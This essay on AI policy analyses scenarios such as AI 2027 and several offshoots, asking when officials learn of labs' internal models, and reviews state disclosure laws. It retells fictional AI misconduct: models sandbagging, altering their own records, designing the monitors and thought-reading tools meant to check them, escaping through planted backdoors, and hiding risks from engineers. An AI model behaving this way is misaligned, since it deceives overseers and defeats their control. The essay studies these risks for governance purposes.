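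These figures cover algorithms only. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which grows at its usual rate in the story. They therefore treat an algorithmic multiplier of 4 as roughly a doubling of overall progress, and 10 as roughly 5. By the same rule, the president's two months equal about four months of overall progress at the normal pace, and one month of Agent-4 equals about two years, which is still a lot for officials to miss.

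The multiplier also measures only relative speed, and a field can run out of things to discover. *AI 2027* gives the example of a field with five to ten years of ordinary progress left before it hits hard limits. At 50 times the usual speed, researchers would reach those limits in about five to ten weeks. After that, officials would miss little algorithmic progress in another month of delay, but they would already have missed the period when their decisions mattered most.

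If the whole takeoff were five times slower, the delays would matter much less. A briefing takes about as long to arrange however fast AI is advancing, and AI would make less progress during the three months a president needs to change his mind if the multiplier were still 4 at the end of them. The severe consequences of official ignorance in *AI 2027* depend at least as much on how fast AI advances in the summer and autumn as on the secrecy.

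### Did officials see the memo before the leak?

In September, OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones they meant to give it. When they add random noise to copies of the model, its performance on some alignment tasks improves, as though it had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Each result could have an innocent explanation. Alignment researchers compile the evidence in an internal memo and ask the company's leaders to stop using Agent-4 until they can test it further.

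AI 2027 never mentions an official seeing this memo before a whistleblower sends it to the *New York Times* in October, but it doesn't rule this out. Fifty officials belong to the silo, and OpenBrain might have told the five from the Institute. The White House is nervous before the news breaks, but the scenario attributes this to the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power. In August OpenBrain had assured the president that its systems were thoroughly tested and fully obedient, and nobody in the scenario corrects this before the leak.

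OpenBrain reports the theft of Agent-2 to the government almost immediately. An AI that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer early one morning and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. OpenBrain wants the government's help against Chinese hackers, whereas a memo about its own model could lead the government to halt its research. If officials did first learn of the memo from the press, OpenBrain kept quiet about that danger despite having the same contacts in Washington as when it reported the theft.

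Officials who are "in the loop" in a scenario may still know only part of what is happening. In AI 2027, the officials inside OpenBrain's silo hear about what the models can do, but perhaps very little about what might be wrong with them.

### Why tell the White House at all?

OpenBrain briefs the executive branch in February because only the executive branch could stop it, and because the White House might find out anyway and be displeased. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a note that the White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing down competitors. OpenBrain benefits from this support in July, when its rivals lobby for immediate regulation but fail because the president is on OpenBrain's side.

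Kokotajlo developed a darker version of the argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an AI Futures Project essay published soon after the scenario. He argues that even lab leaders who cared nothing for the rest of humanity would want to tell the president about their project. If the president knew nothing and an employee came forward with a warning, he might be alarmed and shut the project down. But Kokotajlo writes that the president's first thought about the whistleblower would be "Traitor!" if the leaders had already explained to him that the technology was dangerous and powerful and asked for help in keeping it from China.

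On this account, briefing the president also protects the lab. He joins in keeping the secret, and the White House can help prevent leaks or discredit leakers. He lacks the technical knowledge to judge the lab's safety claims, and he will hesitate to bring in many outside experts because each one might leak. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president.

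The argument explains why a president might know about a secret model while Congress doesn't. Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, though Soviet spies still penetrated it. The argument also predicts that a lab that wants the president as an ally will stress how powerful the model is and how badly China wants it, and say less about evidence that the model is untrustworthy.

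*AI 2027* only partly bears this out. Employees sympathetic to AI safety are pushed out when the Defense Department requires security clearances in May, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. But when the memo leaks, the president's administration considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, tells the public that the company had been out of control, and takes seats on a new committee that oversees it. Public anger has changed what is good for the president, and a briefed official supports the lab only while that does him little political harm.

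### When would a lab prefer silence?

The case for telling the president can be put as a comparison. A self-interested lab will tell him if

*p* × *D* + *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that he finds out anyway, *D* is the damage to the lab if he does, *B* is the value of his help, and *C* is the expected cost of his interference once he knows. In February 2027, all four favour telling him. OpenBrain has a defence contract and thousands of employees, so *p* is high. An angry president could close it, so *D* is large. It needs protection from Chinese hackers, so *B* is large too. And the president listens to technology investors and executives, so *C* is low.

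If a different president were inclined to halt the project or seize it, *C* might outweigh everything else, which would change the answer. In a reply to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that a lab that honestly told the president about superintelligence would end up handing him control of it, through outright nationalisation or something subtler. Lab leaders who believed this, and who distrusted him or wanted the power themselves, would have a strong reason not to tell him.

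Automation also lowers *p*. Kokotajlo expects AI to let a lab do secret research with fewer people than earlier secret technology projects needed, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. He gives this as a reason that secrecy from the public will be feasible, but it applies equally to secrecy from the White House.

Labs may therefore be most tempted to keep quiet near the end. Another LessWrong reader hoped that a well-meaning lab would withhold the final step from the executive branch for a week or two and make some of the last decisions itself. At Agent-4's speed, that delay would hide algorithmic progress that would ordinarily take one to two years. *D* might also shrink, because a lab with a superintelligent AI would have less to fear from an angry president.

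OpenBrain would find it hard to stop briefing the government this late. After the theft of Agent-2, military and intelligence personnel join its security team, and by August the government is tapping its employees' phones. An early briefing brings officials into the building, and they may notice if the briefings stop. But security staff are watching for spies, so they could guard Agent-4 for months without learning that alignment researchers no longer trust it.

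A lab seems more likely to tell the president part of what it knows than to tell him nothing. It can get most of the benefits of candour and avoid most of the drawbacks by describing its model's abilities but leaving out its doubts about the model. Kokotajlo's argument is fairly convincing on why the president would know that a model exists, but it gives no reason to expect the president to know what is wrong with it.

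### How long before the public is told?

Kokotajlo guessed in the same 2025 essay that labs typically announced a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first existed, but he offered no measurements. He said a draft had sat unfinished for a year, so the guess describes the labs of 2024 or 2025. He expected leaders to hold back longer once their models could automate research.

This estimate covers the delay in telling people, which is different from OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, although that is also three to nine months. The two are related because a lab can't keep a capability secret for long if a competitor is about to release something similar.

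The delays in *AI 2027* mostly fit the guess of three to nine months. Four months separate Agent-3 from the release of Agent-3-mini. Agent-4 becomes public after about a month, but only through the leak. The six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview fall below the range, although some of the model's abilities may have existed earlier. One model is not enough to confirm or overturn the estimate. If algorithmic progress ran at four times its ordinary rate, a gap of three to nine months would hide one to three years of ordinary progress.

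Some LessWrong readers doubted that labs could keep much secret. One pointed out that everybody knows what AI still needs, such as better memory and the ability to work on longer tasks, so a lab that is months ahead is probably ahead on those. That inference may be enough for a competitor, but an official who has to justify stopping a trillion-dollar company needs stronger evidence. Another reader thought that investors and people in the industry would basically know what was happening, but that without credible sources everyone else could dismiss it as hype.

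Kokotajlo proposes telling many more people. Once a lab's models pass certain thresholds, he wants it to publish its best internal scores, let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under close monitoring, and maintain a public explanation of why it believes it is not endangering anyone. Employees could criticise the explanation without asking permission. He once opposed this openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind when he concluded that they would race about as hard as they could regardless, and that China would find out anyway.

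The best objection is that publication could tell American rivals things they didn't know and show them which research to copy, since they probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. A reader who raised this thought the speed-up could be large, and another answered that a closer race might do less harm than keeping everyone else ignorant, but neither had figures. If the objection is right, Congress could learn about a frontier model sooner but have less time before the next one.

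### A 6–4 vote

In October, Congress sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain's executives and members of its alignment team. The White House amends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee that includes several government employees and OpenBrain's leaders. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese lab, is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let research continue at almost full speed.

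The scenario splits into two endings at the committee's 6–4 vote. In the race ending the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes to slow down. It has received the same briefings in both, so the briefings alone don't determine the vote, and two members switching sides would reverse the result. AI 2027 doesn't say how many of the ten votes belong to the government, so it is unclear whether officials could have outvoted the company. By this point officials have a good formal position, because they know that Agent-4 exists, have heard the case against it from people at the company that built it, and have a share in the decision.

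After the committee votes to slow down, it gets better evidence. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times as much alignment expertise as before. They question isolated copies of the model about its past research. The copies contradict each other, which finally convinces the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

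In the race ending, nobody does this. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 designs much of the system that is supposed to monitor it. It can predict what evidence would make the committee stop it, and makes sure the committee never sees any. It builds a tool that supposedly reads an AI's thoughts. The tool gives correct answers in every test the humans run, then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

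*AI 2027* notes that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. The committee already wants to believe that its October decision was right, nothing has visibly gone wrong since, and China is close behind. But the plot does require that officials have no independent way to check what they are told. In October, a few dozen outside researchers with access to isolated copies of the AI might have been enough to provide that check. By November, the models that the company trusts to watch Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or working with it.

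The most powerful members of Congress learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper in October. In December, they, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most of them do so for hours a day.

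## Scenarios in which officials are misled or never told

In Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, the chief executive of an AI company deceives officials, whereas in *AI 2027* an AI ends up deceiving the officials who oversee it. Kastner keeps the fictional company OpenBrain and the dates of *AI 2027*, but he assumes that the company can give its AIs the goals it wants and that its chief executive is hungry for power. By August 2027 the chief executive is briefing officials every week, and they never find out what he is doing.

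### The weekly briefing

In July 2027, OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI that programs better than any human. The government still regards AI as an ordinary technology that will matter somewhat for the economy and national security. OpenBrain's chief executive expects officials to panic when they see the next models, and perhaps nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence. In August, the White House realises that an intelligence explosion is under way, and more officials call for oversight. That month, the chief executive secretly has OpenBrain's models trained to serve him personally.

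Kastner gives few details of the briefings. The chief executive uses them to argue that oversight would slow progress and that China is racing to catch up, both of which may well be true, but he conceals whom the AIs will obey. An official might still have been quite satisfied with the briefings, since they come from the top of the company and are never more than a week old. However, *AI 2027* gives a progress multiplier of 25 for August, so OpenBrain makes almost six months of ordinary algorithmic progress between briefings.

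The secret training doesn't fit neatly into the three delays, because they treat a lab as a single body that either knows something or doesn't. The chief executive knows at once, but the rest of the company never finds out, because AI systems do the work and the few employees who help him believe a false explanation. So nobody has anything to leak, whereas in AI 2027 researchers write down the evidence they find against Agent-4 and somebody leaks it.

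Later in 2027 the president creates an Oversight Committee of officials and OpenBrain representatives. The chief executive loses his special access to the company's systems and becomes one of several voters on the committee. The officials appear to have gained control of the AI, but it already works for the chief executive.

Officials even receive a correct warning in 2028, when the heads of rival AI companies suspect OpenBrain's chief executive and demand that their own AIs inspect OpenBrain's. The government agrees, but the inspection finds nothing because OpenBrain's model is too far ahead of the AIs testing it. The rivals still don't believe the result, and officials attribute this to envy, which does play a part. These officials trust the lab too much, whereas officials in most scenarios are too slow to believe what a lab tells them.

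Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. Kastner acknowledges that if nobody can reliably check an AI's goals, the chief executive can't either. An AI that is loyal to him and one that is using him would look the same from outside, so he may be as misled as the officials he is lying to.

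Kastner thinks a government that was worried early enough could prevent the plot, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment. It would need to know what was going on inside AI companies and have tamper-proof monitoring of everyone who works there, including the boss, before AIs could hide their goals. He also thinks the plot is less likely if alignment proves so hard that the government has to coordinate a slowdown, since officials would then be watching the company's internal work closely. The officials in his scenario could have had the information they lacked if they had gained authority over the company before the secret training, not after it.

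### Federal staff in three companies

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is another offshoot of AI 2027, written around the start of 2026. It gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind, and assumes that the US government responds somewhat more competently.

After China steals Agent-2, the White House places military and intelligence staff on the security teams of all three companies. Officials then get another source of evidence because the companies, competing for revenue and investment, release agents in May and June 2027 that can do much of the work people do remotely. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's agent to update the software behind its medication dispensers. The agent removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers conclude from the agent's records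 that it knew of the risk and didn't tell the engineers.

The deaths lead Congress to get involved months earlier than it does in AI 2027. It passes a law requiring AI companies to give the Energy Department the weights of their frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for national security tests. The White House also assigns more federal staff to oversee the companies. Because the product was on sale to customers, officials learned something about AI that the companies might not have volunteered in a briefing.

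In AI 2027, the government seems to learn of the evidence against Agent-4 from a newspaper. Alignment researchers circulate a memo at the end of September, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times* on 10 October. Federal staff have been inside OpenBrain for months, but nothing in the story suggests that any of them passed the memo on. The scenario illustrates how security staff can guard a model without hearing what alignment researchers think of it.

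Once officials do hear, they act quickly. The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to examine each other under the Energy Department's supervision. Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. Despite the ambiguity, the White House decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down before the end of October. The recognition delay is therefore about three weeks at most.

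But officials don't know that in early October, Agent-4 helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and hid the theft from OpenBrain. In November, US intelligence notices that the leading Chinese lab suddenly has a far better model, but officials don't know why. Although they have staff in the building, run their own tests and have a legal right to the model, they shut down Agent-4 without realising that a copy is in China. More frequent briefings would not have helped, because OpenBrain didn't know about the theft either.

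In December the White House gets its most important information from an AI, Elara-3. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally offer Elara-3 a secret deal to divide the resources of space, and Elara-3, which is aligned, reports the whole conversation. The Chinese government also depends on its AI for information, but that AI tells it only about the arms control treaty that accompanies the deal.

### Tests, silos and classified meetings

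*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers policymakers five scenarios with two endings each. The Centre chose the scenarios to be plausible and varied, not to serve as competing forecasts. They differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates. Internal models matter most in the scenarios called Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off.

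**Diplomacy** has the best formal channel for informing officials of the five scenarios. By late 2025, companies are doing their own research with models much more capable than their products. Defence departments in the US and China know little about these models. Around New Year 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, voluntarily gives its latest internal model to CAISI. The testers find that it could greatly speed up the creation of synthetic pathogens if someone got past its safeguards, and they ask for a delay. The chief executive agrees and shows the model to the president in a private meeting. The president then boasts about it at a G7 summit but won't commit to sharing information with the other members.

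CAISI conditionally approves the model, called Nova, in September 2027, after more than eight months of scrutiny. Before its release, Nova had planted backdoors in FrontierAI's systems while helping engineers improve the company's security. After the release, one copy uses them to escape and steals about $140,000 through scams. A non-profit group that studies digital evidence first recognises Nova's writing style in the scam messages. Officials had learned from the tests what Nova could do if a criminal misused it, but very little about what it might do by itself. Senior people at both the company and the testing body resign.

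The response to the escape reduces what outsiders can see. In 2029 the US and China agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, but let them keep developing such models internally. A ban on release can protect the public from misuse, but it can also leave other governments knowing less than before. In one ending, safety institutes outside the US can no longer study the systems they are supposed to make safe, so they have to test their ideas on older models, which may not be clever enough to hide anything.

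In **Arms race**, US officials do most of the misleading. The CIA and the National Security Agency get early access to the best American models in 2025. In mid-2026 FrontierAI shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and the president sets up a secret project with the three leading labs. Only 200 trusted employees and officials know about it, and other company staff are told vague lies.

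In this scenario, information reaches the US executive branch without much trouble, but officials there share little of it. China finds out about the project quickly, while European governments learn of it in 2027 from their own spies. When China steals several models, US officials discover the theft but keep it secret. Congress holds hearings, but administration officials and chief executives reveal as little as possible.

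**Take-off** is the scenario most similar to AI 2027. American labs give officials regular demonstrations from 2025. By 2026 some officials sit on company boards, but the president and his advisers doubt claims that AI will soon improve itself. In 2027 FrontierAI stops releasing its best model, and its executives spend more and more time in classified meetings. Officials there worry about Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. Inside the company, a small team suspects that the AIs are only pretending to be aligned, but executives dismiss the idea. A whistleblower goes public and becomes the target of a smear campaign.

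In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, FrontierAI releases an open model at the end of 2027 and claims to have reached AGI. The model is already five months out of date, in a year when AI agents were driving research at three times the previous pace. The undisclosed progress amounts to 15 months of ordinary research if "the previous pace" means that of unaided humans, or 30 months if it means the pace of 2026, when AI had already doubled the speed of algorithmic development.

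By 2028 the president has realised how much power is building up inside FrontierAI, whose internal models most government departments have never seen. He asks the company to release its best model to the public. This would give officials access too, but only if the company agrees. The chief executive refuses at first and changes his mind only when the AI persuades him.

In the other two scenarios, **Plateau** and **Big AI**, progress is slower and labs have less to hide, but officials can lack good information even when no lab has a secret model. In one ending of Plateau, policymakers treat a real, public breakthrough as a one-off. A company later warns that people have removed the safeguards from its open model, and few take the warning seriously. In Big AI, executives privately tell the president that open models are dangerous. The warning has some basis, since such models have been used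 to make fake videos of him, but the restrictions that follow also protect the executives' companies from competition.

### Could a lab keep it quiet?

Stories can make concealment look easy because the author decides who notices what. Some analytical work examines why a lab would want to hide its progress and whether it could.

Stix and colleagues argue that the first company to automate its researchers might gain an insurmountable lead, which would give companies a stronger commercial reason for secrecy. They collected the few public examples of companies using models internally for long periods. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as good as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

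These examples show that long gaps are possible, but they don't show that anyone was hiding something from the government. OpenAI held Voice Engine back partly out of caution and used it for safety research. The sample is biased towards shorter gaps, since outsiders can't measure the delay for a model that a company never mentions.

Stix and colleagues also calculate how much progress a lab could hide, but they overstate the speedup in their example. They assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and that they would become nine times as efficient each year with AI doing research. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress. But a ninefold gain equals two years of normal progress (3 × 3), so the progress multiplier is 2. A multiplier of 3 would require a 27-fold gain each year. Six months of secrecy in their example would therefore hide 12 months of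 ordinary progress, not 18.

A forum essay on secret intelligence explosions describes them as somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about. Its main argument is that AI workers keep secrets better than people do, because they can't go home or talk to a journalist, and the company can monitor everything they write. Like Kokotajlo, the author expects automation to leave fewer potential whistleblowers, and people might not believe those who remained. An employee who announced that the intelligence explosion had begun would sound like many others who have exaggerated what AI can do. The author thinks evidence of actual harm would be more convincing.

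The most serious objections to secrecy scenarios are that labs face competition and that they need revenue and investors. Customers also produce data that may be useful for training. One commenter added that cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do, which makes a slight lead less valuable, and that the evidence so far mostly counts against secrecy.

The objections are much stronger against years of secrecy than against months. The essay gives a rough guess of $10 billion to $100 billion for the cost of an intelligence explosion, and points out that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company that had already raised the money and built its data centres could survive half a year of disappointed customers. In Take-off, FrontierAI has funding through 2028 and expects private demonstrations to be enough for future investors. But any investor who sees a demonstration might tell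 an official, so private fundraising makes total secrecy harder.

Competition also does only a limited amount to keep officials informed. The three-company scenario assumes a lead of one month, and the pressure to release models gives officials more information. But OpenBrain still uses Agent-4 internally without selling it, and Agent-4 works so fast that even a one-month lead amounts to years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A company with a close rival also has little reason to publish its doubts about its own model.

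The commenter also suggested that if only one or two companies could produce an intelligence explosion, governments would know which companies to watch. That seems right, and it would make total surprise less likely, but the officials in Kastner's scenario are watching the right one.

Relying on a well-informed government is also risky if the informed officials could use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers how one person or a small group could do this, even in an established democracy. It lists three concerns: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AIs with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access by a few people to the most useful capabilities. It considers leaders of AI projects, military officials and heads of state the most likely to attempt a coup. If the president is the one planning a coup, a lab that briefs only the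 president makes matters worse. Reporting to several branches of government would give some protection, as would Forethought's proposal that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent company.

### The scenarios compared

Delays in the table run from when a capability or problem first exists, unless the entry gives a different starting point. The table includes only dates given in the scenarios.

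| Scenario | First official informed | Channel | Delay | Who is left out | What officials get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | None named | Visible progress, public shocks | Open; possibly until mid-explosion | Nearly all of Washington before 2026 or 2027 | Underrate AI for years |
| *AI 2027* | Some of the 50 in OpenBrain's silo | Company briefings | Up to 1 month for Agent-2 | Congress, UK, EU | Focus on hacking; trust assurances of obedience |
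| Kastner's CEO scenario | Unnamed officials | Weekly briefings by the CEO | Up to a week between briefings; secret loyalty never disclosed | Everyone but the CEO, about the loyalty | Think their committee controls the AI |
| Three-company race | White House | Embedded staff, an accident, a leak | Under 2 weeks from memo to leak | The public, about the AIs' deal | Miss the theft of Agent-4 |
| Plateau | None named | Public releases and warnings | Mostly recognition delay | Nobody in particular | Treat a breakthrough as a one-off |
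| Big AI | President | Private lobbying | Not given | Europe | Rely on advice from interested companies |
| Diplomacy | CAISI | Voluntary test | Not given for capability; months for the hidden access | Defence departments, G7 allies | Approve a model that later escapes |
| Arms race | CIA and National Security Agency | Early access | Not given | EU, the public, most company staff | Neglect safety to stay ahead of China |
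| Take-off | Policymakers close to the labs | Demonstrations, classified meetings | Not given for officials; 5 months for the public | Most departments, Europe | Doubt self-improvement; worry mainly about open models |

### Shared authors and shared assumptions

In most of these stories, the executive branch hears about progress inside AI labs before the legislature does, and officials learn about a model's capabilities before its problems. This pattern does not amount to agreement among nine separate forecasts.

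Kastner wrote his scenario with feedback from the AI Futures Project's team and deliberately copied the dates and speed of AI 2027. He says he also drew heavily on Forethought's report. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) credits that report to Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, all of whom Kastner thanks. The three-company scenario came out of the same training programme for AI safety researchers as Kastner's. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped shape it, and Kastner helped with the idea. The three-company scenario took its leaked memo and Oversight Committee from AI 2027.

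The Centre for Future Generations is more independent, but not entirely. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson all gave its authors input or feedback, which the Centre says does not imply endorsement. One of those authors, Daan Juijn, also commented on Kastner's scenario and on the three-company one. Some details are very close to those in AI 2027. AI 2027 has a silo of 200 employees and 50 officials, and Arms race has one of 200 employees and officials combined. In AI 2027, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, and Big AI has a 50% speed-up at about the same time. Stix and colleagues repeat the figure, citing AI 2027. Whether or not the Centre took its numbers from AI 2027, the three 50% figures are not three independent estimates.

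Aschenbrenner's scenario is more independent of the others, since he published first and has officials learn mainly from public events. But he and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI, and the summary of AI 2027 that Manuel reposted on a forum lists experience there among the scenario's sources, along with trends, wargames and expert comments. Both men's ideas about how a lab treats secrets, and how much it tells Washington, may draw heavily on their time at the same company in the same few years.

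## Whether the law makes a lab report an internal model

In most of these stories, labs tell officials about unreleased models voluntarily. In the three-company race, Congress instead makes the labs hand over their models' weights, but only after four hospital patients have died. Real lawmakers acted sooner, with the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models taking effect in August 2025. California passed a law on frontier AI the next month, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it.

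A lab could obey all of these laws in December 2026 without telling anyone in Washington that it had a new internal model. The state laws require large labs to report regularly on the dangers of internal use, but the reports go to a small number of state employees and don't have to mention how much a model speeds up AI research.

### The federal duty that lapsed

The federal government briefly had a stronger rule. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of safety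 tests. The duty began with training, so it also covered models that labs kept in-house. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner assumes without argument that news of a breakthrough would reach the government quickly. That assumption had more legal support in June 2024, when the paper came out and the order was still in force, than it has now. Congress has not replaced the order. According to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), no federal law requires AI companies even to report dangerous incidents.

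### California's confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model. The act defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, and it doesn't count third parties whose main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore doesn't owe this report for a model used only by its own staff and outside testers. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and this part of the law didn't require Anthropic to publish anything during that time.

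Large developers must also send a private summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and explains to the Office in writing.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits what officials learn from these summaries. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include faster AI research, so OpenBrain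 could honestly summarise the risk that Agent-3 would hack something or escape without mentioning that Agent-3 had made algorithmic progress four times faster.

Labs also have a lot of say over when they assess a model. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" in-house. Kwon and Casper point out that the act never defines "extensively" and lets each company set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Daily retraining could therefore make a model far more capable between two summaries without any single change requiring a disclosure. The next summary would give officials the lab's conclusions without the underlying test data.

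A lab that did no assessments would have nothing to summarise, but it would probably still break the law. The law requires the lab's framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and requires the lab to follow that framework.

At the Office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through records requests. The act allows the Office and the state attorney general to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. This permission doesn't mention internal-use summaries, although Kwon and Casper describe it as covering reports generally. The act doesn't expressly forbid the Office from sending a summary to the federal government, but officials with orders to restrict access might hesitate without clearer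 authority.

An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models, but amendments replaced this with the confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest labs that count as large, which make just over $500 million a year. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

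The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so federal secrecy could override it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain signs a contract with the Defense Department in late 2026. If that contract made work on Agent-3 secret, OpenBrain could argue that it no longer had to give California a summary. State officials might then stop receiving information about the model at the same time as federal officials started receiving it.

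### A stolen model might not count as an incident

A lab must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Most kinds of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the risk has materialised. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which can count even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

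In *AI 2027*, Chinese hackers steal Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain would have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident only if it led to injuries or a catastrophe.

The same problem arose in real life in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked experts to recommend changes to state law. According to Random Length News, these include adding loss-of-control incidents such as that attack to the definition. His administration evidently thought the existing wording didn't clearly cover them.

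The evidence against Agent-4 fits the rule on deception better, but it is ambiguous, so OpenBrain could claim that it had not yet discovered an incident. Even if OpenBrain admitted that it had, a progress multiplier of 50 means it would make 750 days of ordinary algorithmic progress, or about two years' worth, before the 15-day deadline.

The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Kastner's chief executive would probably break this rule if he told officials that his company's AIs posed no danger, because he had secretly trained them to serve him. OpenBrain's assurance to the president that its models were obedient might be legal, since its tests could have led the company to believe it. In both cases, the attorney general could enforce the ban only after finding out that the statement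 was false.

### Employees can tell federal officials

If a lab has an internal model and no incident, the clearest way for Washington to learn of the model under the California act is from an employee. The act bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a danger or violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

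Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. OpenBrain has 200 employees in the Agent-2 silo, and the definition would probably include the 50 who work on security, dangerous capabilities and alignment. It would exclude most of those who improve the models, although they know best how fast the research is going. They would still have California's general protection for employees who report violations of the law, but a lab can automate its research without breaking the law.

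*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. Contractors lost their protection, which matters if a lab hires outsiders to test its models. This part of the act doesn't protect disclosures to newspapers either, so an employee who sent the Agent-4 memo to the *New York Times* couldn't rely on it.

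Employees who qualify have fairly strong rights. If they show that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done in response. Officers and directors receive these reports at least quarterly, but not reports that accuse them. In Kastner's story, that rule would let employees complain about the chief executive without him receiving the complaint, but he kept the training secret, so almost nobody had anything to report.

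### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats most of California's definitions word for word. Labs send their reports to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. That standard would make it harder for OpenBrain to postpone a report on Agent-4 by calling the evidence inconclusive. At a multiplier of 50, a lab could still make about five months of ordinary progress before the deadline.

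New York also has more control over the regular summaries. A lab that wants to replace the three-month schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to choose a reasonable schedule and inform the state. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets the office pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities, so it could send a summary to the White House, CAISI or a congressional committee, but it doesn't have to.

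The law exempts internal-use reports from public records requests if labs file them under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. This appears to be a mistake, and a court would probably conclude that the legislature meant to keep the reports confidential.

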